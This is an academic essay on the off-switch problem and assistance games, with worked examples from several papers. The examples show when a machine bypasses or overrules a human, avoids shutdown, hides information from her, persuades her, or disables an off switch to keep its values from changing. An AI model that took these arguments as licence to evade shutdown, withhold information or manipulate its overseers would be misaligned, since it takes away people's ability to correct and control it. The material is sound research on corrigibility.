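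Using an expert's information to make your own decision can be better than letting the expert decide, even when the expert deserves to be trusted with your decisions. A small formal example from Dorst and colleagues can be retold with a weather forecaster. She is certain of rain a quarter of the time and certain of dry weather another quarter, and she is right in both cases. The other half of the time, she gives rain a 60% chance when the chance is really 50%. You are offered a bet that pays 9 if it rains and loses 11 if it doesn't.

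- Deciding alone, you think rain is 50% likely, so you turn the bet down and get 0.
- If she decides, she takes the bet when she is certain of rain and also when she says 60%. That is worth ¼ × 9 − ½ × 1 = 1.75.
- If you hear her forecast and then decide, you take the bet only when she is certain of rain. That is worth ¼ × 9 = 2.25.

The last half point comes from hearing how confident she is. If she told you only "take it" or "leave it", you would do best to follow her. So a machine that can read a person's hesitation may have reason to overrule her in cases where a machine that hears only her yes or no would not.

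Most experts deserve this kind of trust only on certain questions. Dorst and colleagues would defer to a forecaster about the weather but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. This matters for an off switch because Harriet's decision to press it depends both on what she wants from a hotel, where she is the authority, and on what she believes about this one, where Robbie may know more. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that a machine with private information may avoid shutdown even when assisting a perfectly rational human.

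### Obedience and other kinds of control

If a machine shuts down whenever it should, does it matter whether it does so because somebody told it to? Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define several properties that the word "corrigible" tends to run together:

| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Obedience | The machine shuts down whenever the human asks it to |
| Vigilance | The human asks for shutdown whenever she should expect to be better off with it |
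| Caution | Shutting the machine down does no harm on average |
| Shutdown instructability | The machine is obedient and cautious, and ensures that the human is vigilant |
| Shutdown alignment | The machine shuts down whenever the human should want it to, asked or not |
| Non-obstruction | The human would still do at least as well as with a shutdown if her values, and her requests with them, had been different |

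The list includes caution because an obedient machine could otherwise make itself indispensable. Even a vigilant person won't ask the machine to switch off if doing so would cause a disaster.

Their example is a chatbot whose user may or may not want to keep talking. One version lets her decide and does as she says. Another manipulates her into asking for the opposite of what she wants, then does the opposite of what she asks. This second version stops exactly when she would want it to, so it is shutdown aligned, but it is neither obedient nor honest. If she wanted only obedience, she would be better off with it switched off.

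A machine that only wants the human's information aims at shutdown alignment, as Carey and Everitt note of assistance games, and achieves it only if it understands the person well enough. They prove that a shutdown-aligned machine will obey a vigilant human under certain conditions, mainly that the machine thinks she may be right whenever she asks for shutdown. Shutdown alignment requires the machine to shut down every time she is right to ask, so it must comply even if the chance that she is right is small. A machine that maximizes expected utility will risk ignoring her request if it expects a better result on average, as Robbie did when it thought Harriet 84% likely to dislike the hotel.

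Carey and Everitt also prove that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to non-obstruction, for changes in the person's values that don't make her less vigilant. This is a reason to want obedience even from a machine that already knows what people want, because obedience protects them if their wants turn out to be different. They suggest making obedience, vigilance and caution fixed constraints on whatever else the machine does. But vigilance and caution are defined by the person's true utility function, which designers don't have. Obedience is easier to specify, although it still requires a definition of shutdown that covers any work the machine has passed on to other systems.

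People may also value a machine's obedience for its own sake. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that an agent that cares about respecting human preferences will probably care whether it tries to avoid an order that expresses them. In Neth's example, with an error rate of 2%, Robbie would accept Harriet's "no" if being overruled made her more than 2.8 points worse off. It would then prefer to book without asking, unless being bypassed also made her more than about 0.3 points worse off. Her objection to being overruled or bypassed gives Robbie a reason to defer that has nothing to do with information, but Robbie has to know how much she minds.

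### When the machine would rather not know

In the cases so far, the robot has always been willing to learn the human's answer. Neth argues that some machines would not be, because they would not satisfy the theorem's assumptions about expected utility and updating.

The original off-switch result holds more broadly than this suggests. If Harriet never errs and her decision takes effect automatically, waiting is never worse than the alternatives for any value of U, so even a robot that considered only the worst case would have no reason not to wait. Neth acknowledges in a footnote that aversion to information becomes a reason not to defer when the robot hears Harriet's answer and then chooses for itself.

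Some decision theories depart from expected utility by giving extra weight to bad outcomes. Lara Buchak, who developed one, argued in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010) that it is sometimes irrational to look for more evidence, because the risk of misleading evidence outweighs the gain from evidence that isn't misleading. As Campbell-Moore and Salow explain in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (2019), the value of an option in her theory is the value of its worst outcome plus each improvement on that outcome multiplied by r(p), where *p* is the probability of doing at least that well. This is ordinary expected utility when r(p) = p, while r(p) = p² gives less weight to improvements and more to the worst case.

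They use a lottery with 100 tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe option | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Gamble | $0 | $2,000 | $1,000 |

If utility equals money and r(p) = p², the gamble is worth 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.1² × 1,000 = 990.1, so the agent takes the safe option. Now suppose it can first learn for free whether its ticket is one of the first eleven. If it is, the gamble is worth (10/11)² × 2,000, or about 1,653, and the agent will switch to it. If it isn't, the two options pay the same. Learning this therefore has the same result as choosing the gamble, which the agent currently values less than the safe option, so it prefers not to learn.

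Suppose the agent runs a power grid. The safe option is to keep the grid running, and the gamble is to shut it down. An operator calls for a shutdown if the ticket is one of the first eleven. The agent would comply if it heard the call, so it prefers not to hear it.

Another way is to allow imprecise probabilities, where the agent has a range of probabilities for a claim instead of a single number. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, examine what information is worth to such an agent. Suppose a hotel is worth +10 to Harriet with probability 60% and −10 otherwise, so booking it has an expected value of 2. Robbie can ask Harriet, who will nod or shake her head, but it doesn't know whether a nod means "yes" where she comes from and assigns no probability to either meaning. After either gesture, the probability that she likes the hotel could then be anything from 0 to 1.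 If Robbie judges each option by its worst case, it will drop the booking whichever gesture she makes. It can foresee this, so it books without asking.

A machine may also doubt its own reasoning. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that an agent unsure of updating correctly can be rationally required to turn down free and relevant information. Neth thinks advanced machines will have such doubts, because exact updating by Bayes' rule is computationally intractable in general, and a machine that understands itself as a physical system will realize that its updating might go wrong.

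Suppose Harriet never errs, but there is a 2% chance that Robbie will misinterpret her answer and act on the mistake. For the hotel worth −10 to +90, listening is then worth 40.5 − 41 × 0.02, or about 39.7, which is less than the 40 Robbie would get by booking without hearing her. But Robbie doesn't have to interpret a switch that Harriet presses herself, so deferring is still worth 40.5. A robot that might misinterpret a human's answer can therefore prefer a binding veto to advice.

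### The erring human and the prior

One could reply to Neth's hotel example that Robbie is right not to defer. If people sometimes give the wrong answer, a machine designed to do what is best for them should sometimes overrule them, as Milli and colleagues argue and as the car with the toddler illustrates. Neth accepts that Robbie acts rationally and that its behaviour looks acceptable if its prior is reasonable, but the same reasoning can look very bad if the prior is strange.

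Uncertainty about the objective was supposed to spare designers from specifying human preferences correctly. If people never err, the robot will let them switch it off under almost any prior, but if they may err, the prior determines whether it does. Neth presumes that a correct prior is as hard to specify as a correct objective, and calls it "cold comfort" that the robot would still listen.

The two tasks are probably not equally hard, because a prior can be somewhat wrong and still produce deference. Suppose Harriet answers wrongly 5% of the time and the evidence supports a range of −40 to +60 for the hotel. Robbie will defer with any range of the same width whose lower end is between about −81 and −19. A designer who puts the hotel at −20 to +80 has overestimated it by 20 points and still gets a robot that waits. One who puts it at −10 to +90 gets a robot that books at once. Given the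 evidence, booking at once is worth 10 to Harriet, while waiting is worth 16.7. A robot with a fixed objective, by contrast, never gains from waiting.

The tolerance shrinks as people make more mistakes, and nobody can tell how much of it is left by watching the robot in easy cases. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) leaves open whether designers could use what they know about human utility to build priors that favour deferring.

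Neth worries mainly about irreversible actions. Russell imagines a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. A robot that was confident in the plan, and slightly doubtful that it would hear people's real preferences, might go ahead without asking, even if it had deferred correctly about every hotel.

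## What do assistance games add when human and machine respond to each other?

Assistance games add a human who can choose her actions to teach the machine, and a machine that has to interpret those actions. The firm's market test had a fixed accuracy, and Harriet used the off switch according to a fixed rule. In a full assistance game, neither player's behaviour is fixed in advance, and each player's best policy depends on the other's. More information still never makes the pair worse off if they play as well as possible together, but it can make the machine defer less.

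### The game and its reduction to one player

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the game by seven ingredients:

- a set of world states *s*
- a set of actions for the human and another for the robot
- the probabilities of the next state, given the current state and both actions
- a set of possible reward parameters θ, which describe the human's preferences
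- a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which both players receive
- a prior over the first state and θ, which both players know
- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

A chance move picks θ at the start and shows it only to the human. At each step, both players see the state, act, and see what the other did. The robot's policy can depend on the states and actions it has seen but not on the rewards, because they might reveal θ. A pair of policies is optimal if no other pair has a higher expected total reward. The reward includes no bonus for teaching or learning, so the human teaches and the robot learns only when doing so leads to more of what she wants.

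Games in which players share a payoff but see different things are usually very hard to solve. An assistance game is easier because θ is the only thing one player knows and the other doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a coordinator who sees what the robot sees. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes how the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a decision rule, which is a list of what to do for each possible θ. The coordinator then watches what the human does and updates its belief. This is a POMDP, the model Boutilier used for preference elicitation, with the world state and θ as its hidden state. The robot therefore needs to remember only the current state and its belief about θ.

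The coordinator chooses the human's rule, which determines the probability of each of her actions given each θ. Those probabilities are fixed in the value-of-information theorem, but here the coordinator chooses them through the rule, and so designs the experiment as well as acting on its result.

The reduced problem is large because the coordinator's rule must specify an action for Harriet at each value she might place on an item. If she has three possible actions and her value could be any whole number of cents from 0 to 100, there are 3¹⁰¹ possible rules, more than 10⁴⁸. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also concede that nobody can program a human to follow the coordinator's rule.

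The reduction is simpler if the human's policy is fixed, because she is then part of the robot's environment, as in the assistants that Fern and colleagues built. The robot again faces a POMDP, and the value-of-information theorem applies unchanged. The interesting cases are those in which she adjusts to the robot.

### The paperclip game

In Russell's example game, Harriet can make two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. Robbie sees what she makes and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ dollars to Harriet and a staple is worth 1 − θ dollars. Robbie initially treats all values of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

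Suppose a paperclip is worth 49 cents to the human and a staple is worth 51 cents. If Robbie weren't there, she would make two staples, worth $1.02, instead of one of each, worth $1.00. But Robbie would take two staples as a sign that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth $45.90, for a total of $46.92. If she makes one of each, she gives up 2 cents, but Robbie makes 50 of each, for a total of $51.00. *Provably Beneficial AI* (Russell, 2019) compares these two totals.

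Harriet's best choice depends on how Robbie will interpret it, and Robbie's interpretation depends on how she chooses. Russell breaks the circle by starting with a simple strategy for Harriet and letting each player in turn reply as well as possible to the other:

1. Harriet acts as if she were alone. She makes two of whichever item she prefers, and one of each only if θ is exactly 0.50.
2. If Robbie sees two paperclips, it concludes that θ lies between 0.50 and 1, with an average of 0.75. It makes 90 paperclips, worth $67.50 on average. By the same reasoning it answers two staples with 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it makes 50 of each, because 90 of either would be worth only $45.
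3. Harriet now compares three totals: 92(1 − θ) for starting with two staples, 92θ for starting with two paperclips, and 51 for starting with one of each. One of each is best if 51 is greater than both 92θ and 92(1 − θ), that is, if

   41/92 < θ < 51/92,

   or between about 44.6 and 55.4 cents.
4. If Robbie now sees one of each, it concludes that θ lies in that band. The average is still 0.50, so its reply doesn't change, and neither does hers.

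How much is the teaching worth? Averaging over all the values that θ might take gives these totals:

| What Robbie has to go on | Harriet's expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Nothing, so it makes 50 of each | $51.50 |
| Harriet's choice, made as if she were alone | $69.00 |
| Harriet's choice, made to teach | $69.27 |
| The exact value of θ | $69.28 |

Most of the gain comes from Robbie watching Harriet, which is the ordinary value of information, with Harriet in the role of the market test. Harriet's teaching adds 27 cents, nearly all of the remaining gain. Russell writes that Robbie acts just as it would if it knew her preferences exactly, which is true except in two ranges just outside the band, each about an eighth of a cent wide. In those ranges, a fully informed Robbie would make 50 of each, but Harriet still gets more by making two of one kind.

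Teaching can matter more in larger problems. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a human who steers a robot around a grid where some areas are worth more than others. The robot then has to navigate on its own from a random square. An expert who isn't trying to teach goes straight to the best area and stays there, so the robot learns little about the rest of the grid. In their example, a human who is trying to teach visits both good areas. Across 500 random sets of preferences, robots did better on every measure after the teaching route. This is a problem for designers who assume that people demonstrate a task by doing it in the best way, because someone who understands how the robot learns has a reason to demonstrate it differently.

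### Agreeing on a code

The game has at least two equilibria, meaning pairs of strategies that neither player can improve by changing alone. Russell describes Harriet's strategy in one of them as a simple code that emerges from the analysis, and writes that this equilibrium is the only one. In another, Robbie answers two paperclips with 90 staples, and two staples with 90 paperclips. A Harriet who clearly prefers staples then makes two paperclips, because that gets her the 90 staples. Robbie's reversed reading of her choice is therefore correct, and neither of them gains by changing alone. This backwards code is worth $68.28 on average, about a dollar less than the code Russell describes.

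The loss is much greater if the players use different codes. If staples are worth a dollar each and paperclips nothing, Harriet makes two staples under the natural code. If Robbie interprets them using the backwards code, he makes 90 paperclips, and she ends up with $2 instead of $92. Nobody would choose the backwards code here, but the sensible code may be less obvious in longer games. A market test doesn't have this problem because the firm knows what a favourable result means.

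Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left this coordination problem for later work. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan and Bedaywi (2026) study two players who learn over many rounds. The human sees the state of the world, and the assistant sees only her actions. The paper gives the first efficient algorithms with a guarantee for this setting. Over enough rounds, the players' average payoff approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best joint policy would have earned. The paper also proves that guaranteeing a higher fraction is computationally intractable. If the players share a string of random numbers, they approach this level faster, because their total shortfall from it grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds instead of its three-quarters power. The optimal pairs in this literature therefore describe what two players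 could achieve with perfect coordination, and real players may achieve much less.

### What assistance does that separate reward learning does not

Rohin Shah and colleagues made the best-known case for assistance games in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). They compare an assistant with a system that first learns a reward function from human feedback and then, as a separate step, maximizes it. The assistant does both with a single policy, so it can take account of how its actions affect what it will learn. They describe three behaviours that result:

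- **Planning around later feedback.** A kitchen robot can make the pastry while its owner is out, since every pie needs pastry, and ask about the filling when she comes back.
- **Asking only what matters.** The robot asks a question only if the answer bears on something it may have to do.
- **Learning from ordinary actions.** If the owner starts peeling apples, the robot can infer which pie she wants without any formal feedback.

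These are advantages over a system that separates learning from acting, but a robot would do all three even if the human followed a fixed policy and did not respond to it. It would make the pastry first for the same reason that the planner waits before flooding the valley, and it would skip irrelevant questions because they are worth no more than the 60% market test. Teaching, however, requires the human to take into account what the robot will infer.

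### The theory of teams

Economists studied groups with a shared payoff long before assistance games were introduced. Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner, who collected their work in *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972), defined a team as several people who want the same thing but know different things and control different actions. They asked what rule each member should follow, and how much the team gains if a given member learns a given fact. An assistance game is a team of two that acts over time, in which only one member knows what the team wants. Harsanyi's device lets us treat what the team wants like any other fact that a member might know privately.

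Marschak and Radner also distinguished the best set of rules from a set that no member can improve alone, which they called person-by-person satisfactory. The backwards paperclip code is person-by-person satisfactory but not the best. But in their theory an organizer decides who makes which decisions, while in the off-switch game the robot, which is one of the members, does.

A version of the value-of-information theorem holds for teams. In 1951 David Blackwell showed that, for a single decision-maker, one experiment is at least as good as another for every decision exactly when the second can be reproduced by adding noise to the first. Ehud Lehrer, Dinah Rosenberg and Eran Shmaya extended this result to games with common interests in 2010. They had to restrict the kind of noise, because with two players some processing that destroys information overall can still help.

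Suppose Harriet sees one coin and Robbie sees another, and an action is worth +1 if the coins match and −1 if they don't. If they can't talk, the best they can do in an off-switch game is an average of ¼, for instance if Robbie proposes the action when its coin is heads and Harriet permits it when hers is. If each instead sees only a report of whether the coins match, together they know less than before, since neither knows how either coin fell. But they can now take the action exactly when the coins match, for an average of ½, because each has information that depends on both coins.

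Lehrer and colleagues rule this out by allowing only noise that acts on each player's observation separately, or that depends on a shared random number unrelated to the state. With that restriction, the theorem still holds. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* restates it to say that, when both players play optimally, one arrangement of who sees what gives at least as high a payoff as another in every such game if and only if the second can be produced from the first by adding noise of this kind. The players must share a payoff for this to hold, because when their interests compete, making a fact public can leave all of them worse off.

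### Deleting files

The same paper, by Andrew Garber, Russell and colleagues, applies this to an off switch. In the original game, the human knew U and everything the robot knew, but in this version each player knows something the other doesn't.

A user wants her assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with even odds, and only she knows which. The assistant gets hold of some code, which is equally likely to be written for the old version or the new one, and only the assistant knows which. It can run the code at once, drop it, or wait for her decision. Dropping it is worth 0, and running it is worth:

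| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user can judge the code only by her version. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she stops it. On 2.0 it is worth 2, so she lets it run. Always waiting therefore yields an average of 1.

Under the best policy, the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks permission to run modern code. The user knows this policy, so she can infer from a request for permission that the code is modern. She correctly stops it on 1.0 and permits it on 2.0. The average payoff is (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4, or 7/4, and the assistant bypasses a perfectly rational human half the time.

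It does so because an assistant that always waited would get the wrong decision about legacy code every time. The user would stop the code on 1.0, where it works, and permit it on 2.0, where it fails. Her reasoning is sound, but she can't see which code she is judging, so on legacy code she is an anti-expert. Running that code at once is worth 1 on average, and deferring to her is worth −½. Learning her decision and then doing the opposite would be worth 1½, but the game doesn't allow that move. The assistant could therefore benefit from her information without accepting her decision. In Neth's hotel example that required errors, but here it can happen simply because each player knows something the other doesn't.

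If the user could also see the type of code, the assistant could leave every decision to her and they would average 2. This follows from a more general result. A player's observation is redundant if it adds nothing about the state to what the other player's observation already shows. If the assistant's observation is redundant, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant always waits, and if the human's is redundant, there is one in which the assistant never waits. Neither player has to know the whole state, so a human who is unsure about the hotel can still be the right one to decide, as long as Robbie knows nothing relevant that she doesn't. The result generalizes the original off-switch theorem and shows that the theorem depends on Harriet knowing more than Robbie as well as being rational.

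Whether the assistant needs to defer can depend on what it and the user can tell each other. If the assistant can describe the code fully, the user knows everything it knows, so it can always defer to her. It never needs to defer if she can describe her situation fully to it, and this might be the case for a machine that understands people very well.

### More information and less deference

Most cases fall between these extremes, and one might expect a better-informed human to get more deference. A second version of the game shows that she may get less. The user's system is now version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, each equally likely, and the code is of type A or type B:

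| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Compare what the two players earn if the assistant waits every time and if it runs code A without asking:

| What the user can see | Assistant always waits | Assistant runs A, waits with B |
|---|---|---|
| First digit of the version | 1 | 5/6 |
| Full version number | 7/6 | 4/3 |

When the user sees only the first digit, the assistant should always wait. When she sees the whole number, it should run code A without asking. The shared payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, as the theorem of Lehrer and colleagues guarantees, and the assistant defers half as often.

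Her new knowledge improves her answers about code B but makes her answers about code A worse. When she knows only the first digit, she blocks all code on versions 1.0 and 1.1, including code A where it would do harm. Once she can recognize version 1.1, she has reason to permit code there, because code B gains 3 and code A loses only 2. Permitting code A is a mistake, and her answers about it are now worse than no answers, so the assistant stops asking for them.

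The single-agent theorem doesn't predict this because it has only one decision-maker. It compares expected payoffs, which behave here as the theorem predicts, but it doesn't address which of two decision-makers should choose. A single-agent calculation for the robot also takes as given π, the chance that the human permits an action. When she learns something, π changes for every action at once, and it can get worse for some of them. It changes again if she infers something from the robot's asking.

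Other obvious remedies can fail in the same way. Garber and colleagues construct games in which the assistant waits less because it knows less, and others in which it waits less because the human can send it fewer messages. In one family of games, letting the assistant send one more message changes it from always waiting to almost never waiting.

All this assumes that the user works out what a request for permission implies. If she doesn't, even the payoff can fall when she learns more. Suppose code A is worth −6, −2 and +3 on the three versions, and code B is worth +1, +3 and +1. The assistant should run B without asking and ask about A. A user who sees only the first digit of the version number stops A on both older versions, for an average payoff of 8/6. A user who sees the full number permits A on version 1.1, because A and B average out to a gain on that version, and the average payoff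 falls to 1. She would have stopped A there if she had realized that the assistant asks only about A. Experiments suggest that many people who can't coordinate beforehand reason in roughly this limited way.

The assistant acts without consulting the user only when this raises her expected payoff. Garber and colleagues argue that a policy that maximizes this payoff by avoiding shutdown could still be bad, because the payoff in the model may leave out part of what people care about. They don't estimate how often games like these occur outside their examples, so the paper is best read as a set of counterexamples to simple remedies.

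### Interfering with what the human sees

An assistant that can affect what the human observes can also hide things from her. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) ask whether an assistant that completely shares the human's goals would ever do this. They count an action as interference if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but given her strictly more information, in Blackwell's sense. They find three reasons for such an assistant to interfere.

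The first is to pass on something the assistant knows. Suppose Robbie has learned that one of two hotels has closed. It can't send Harriet a message, but it can remove a hotel from the list she is reading. Removing the closed hotel deprives her of its price and reviews, but tells her that she can't stay there. This can be the best action even if Harriet plays perfectly, which seems to violate the theorem that free information never hurts. Emmons and colleagues explain this by looking at whole policies instead of single actions. A policy of removing closed hotels may leave her better informed overall than a policy of removing nothing. They prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy as a whole doesn't interfere, which they see as extending the classical theorem to cooperating players.

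The second reason is to find out what she wants. Suppose a sign on the counter warns that today's tea is cold. Harriet will take coffee even if she usually prefers tea, so Robbie won't learn which she likes better. If Robbie covers the sign, she will pick her favourite. She may get a cold cup of tea, but that may be worthwhile if Robbie can then bring her the right drink for a year. This reason applies when the human considers only the immediate result of her choice. It no longer applies if she plays optimally or can tell the assistant what she prefers.

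The third is to protect her from her own errors. Suppose a noisily rational Harriet with β = 10 is choosing between two hotels, one of which is better for her by either 20 or 100 points, with even odds. If she knows the gap is 20, she picks the worse hotel 12% of the time. If she knows only that the gap averages 60, she almost never does. Compared with always getting the worse hotel, she gains 58.8 points on average when she knows the size of the gap and 59.9 when she knows only the average, so a Robbie that maximizes her payoff would hide the size from her.

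Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" here, because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities. She is less certain than she might have been, but she isn't misled. People seldom know a machine's policy in that much detail, though, and someone who takes the shortened list of hotels at face value may well end up with false beliefs. In the experiments, assistants with more private information had a stronger incentive to interfere. In these games the human also needs information, and the machine controls part of her supply. (A machine might also act on her preferences themselves, which is a separate problem.)

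### AssistanceZero

For years researchers tested assistance games only on very small problems, with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A human and an assistant build a house together in a version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks. Only the human can see the plan of the house. Both gain a point for each block that either one correctly places or removes, and lose a point for each mistake.

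A standard learning method, PPO, failed at this. Early in training, placing blocks mostly lost points, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing. Even with adjustments, it built only 7% of the house. AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go by searching ahead through possible moves. That search requires the rewards and the result of each move, which an assistant doesn't have. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to predict the goal and the human's next action, then searches using those predictions to choose its actions.

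Laidlaw and colleagues compared it with assistants trained in roughly the way companies train language models, by imitating people. With a simulated human, the results were:

| Assistant | House completed | Human's actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretrained to predict human actions | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also trained to imitate an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
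| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human helper.

These experiments test helpfulness, and show that a machine can act well while unsure which of an enormous number of possible goals the player has. They do not test deference, because the game has no off switch and the assistant cannot ask for permission. The closest thing to deference is its response to corrections. When it built a wall too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it worked out the right height and removed the others. Nobody measured how it would respond to a correction it had reason to think was mistaken.

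In their experiments, Laidlaw and colleagues trained the assistant against a fixed model of a human, which they based on 18 recorded sessions with five people. Because the model didn't adapt to the assistant, they solved the single-agent version of the problem, in which the human is part of the environment and doesn't plan to teach the assistant.

One footnote in the paper does bear on control. To get PPO to do more, Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself. They warn that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the human from building so that it could place the blocks instead. In an assistance game, the assistant shares the human's whole reward, so it gets the same credit for a block whoever places it and has no reason to compete with her for the work.

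## Can the machine influence the evidence about its own objective?

A capable machine can influence the evidence about its own objective, because it learns what people want from what they say and do, and it can affect both. It has a reason to do so if its designers define the objective as whatever the human ends up saying, since it can then steer her towards the answer that is easiest to satisfy. If they define the objective as a preference she already has, steering her only makes her words and actions less reliable evidence of that preference.

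A firm that can test a product wants profit whether or not it runs the test, and whatever the result. The test only helps it learn how to make that profit. Robbie's evidence, by contrast, is about what Robbie should aim for, and it comes from Harriet, whom Robbie can talk to, flatter or wear down. Robbie can also block some of this evidence, because if it disables the off switch, it will never learn whether she would have pressed it. The value-of-information theorem assumes that the decision-maker doesn't shape the evidence, so its guarantee doesn't cover a robot that can.

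### Coffee, tea and persuasion

Suppose coffee is worth 10 if Harriet wants coffee, tea is worth 4 if she wants tea, and the wrong drink is worth 0. Robbie thinks she is equally likely to want either one. It can ask her honestly, or it can spend 1 point on talking her into saying "coffee" whichever she wants.

If Robbie's objective is to serve whatever she says, asking honestly is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 4 = 7. Persuading her guarantees that she says "coffee" and is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so Robbie persuades her.

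If Robbie's objective is to serve what she already wants, asking honestly is again worth 7. But after persuasion she says "coffee" whatever she wanted before, so Robbie learns nothing from her answer. Coffee is still the better guess and is worth ½ × 10 = 5, or 4 after subtracting the 1 point for persuading her.

| | Objective: what she will say | Objective: what she already wants |
|---|---|---|
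| Ask honestly | 7 | 7 |
| Persuade her, then serve coffee | 9 | 4 |

With the preference-based objective, persuading Harriet is even worse than serving coffee without asking, which is worth 5. Persuasion is worthwhile under the answer-based objective until the effort it takes lowers Robbie's payoff by more than 3. Making Harriet harder to persuade therefore helps only until Robbie gets better at persuading her.

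Both versions of Robbie score 7 for honest asking, so a designer who tested them only where persuasion was impossible would see identical behaviour. A programmer can create the answer-based objective without intending to, by writing "set the objective to whatever she says" into a machine that can predict what she will say.

### Why a fixed preference removes the incentive

Write θ for Harriet's preference, *a* for what Robbie does and *e* for what it then observes. If nothing Robbie does can change θ, the prior P(θ) is the same for every *a*. Averaging the posterior over everything Robbie might observe gives

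Σₑ P(e | a) P(θ | e, a) = Σₑ P(θ, e | a) = P(θ | a) = P(θ).

So the expected posterior equals the prior, whatever Robbie does. If Robbie asks honestly, its probability that she wants coffee goes from 50% to either 100% or 0%, equally often. If it persuades her, the probability stays at 50%. If persuasion works on only half of tea drinkers, Robbie hears "coffee" three times in four and moves to 67%, and otherwise hears "tea" and moves to 0%. The average is 50% in each case, so no plan can raise the expected probability that she wanted the drink that scores higher.

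Robbie can still affect how far its posterior moves, which determines the evidence's value. Before subtracting the cost of persuasion, honest asking is worth 7, persuasion that works half the time 6, and persuasion that always works 5. A robot with this objective therefore does best when Harriet's answers are as informative as possible. The equality fails under the answer-based objective, because persuasion raises the probability that coffee is the right target from 50% to 100%.

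### An agent that avoids the question

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) described this problem before the off-switch game appeared. An agent engages in motivated value selection if it acts on its current values to influence which values it will acquire. It could do this without lying, for example by choosing whom to ask, waiting until they are tired, or wording the question ambiguously.

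Armstrong's example comes from an Eddie Izzard sketch. An agent thinks it equally likely that baking cakes is right and that killing people is right. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and each cake or death is worth 1 if that is the right thing to do. If the agent acts at once, it causes three deaths, for an expected value of ½ × 3 = 1.5. Asking first should be worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2, so it ought to ask. Two design errors can stop it from asking.

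In the naive error, the agent judges its later actions by its present values. If people say "cake", it will bake one cake, which it now values at 0.5. If they say "death", it will cause three deaths, which it now values at 1.5. Asking appears to be worth only 1, so it doesn't ask.

The sophisticated error is harder to spot. The agent correctly judges each action by the values it will have at the time, and it has worked out that people will say "cake". But its values change only when it hears the answer. Asking leads to one cake, worth 1, while not asking leaves it undecided and lets it count three deaths as 1.5. It therefore avoids asking. If the answer came through an off switch, the same agent would have a reason to disable the switch.

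To prevent this, Armstrong proposes a rule called conservation of expected ethics, under which no action may change the expected probability that a given set of values is correct. An agent that knows people will say "cake" must then already value cake. The rule requires the same equality as in Robbie's case, and it applies Skyrms's condition on genuine learning to values.

The rule has to hold given any fact, as well as overall. Suppose the right thing for an agent to make is either cake or something else, with a 50% chance of each. It can make three of the easier option or one of the harder, and will find out which is easier before acting. If it learns nothing else, it will make three of the easier option, and can expect 1.5 of the right thing on average. If a reliable source tells it that the right option is the harder one, it will make only one of the right thing, so it would rather not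 hear this. The overall probability that cake is right stays at 50%, but the probability that cake is right given that cake is easier to make falls from 50% to zero.

Armstrong did not know how to build an agent that met the full rule, and proposed a substitute. Whenever the agent's values change, its designers add a constant to its utility so that it expects to be exactly as well off as if the change had failed. The agent then neither resists nor seeks the change. But it also has no reason to protect the mechanism that updates its values, and it will sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain according to its present values.

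### Rigging and influencing

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines the problem in general terms, treating a learning process as a rule that takes everything the agent has done and observed and returns a probability for each possible reward function. The process is unriggable if the agent's actions cannot change the average reward function it expects to end up with. It is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent cannot change, so that learning is ordinary inference about those facts.

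In the running example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1.

| What the child believes | Learning process |
|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently | Unriggable but influenceable |
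| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable |

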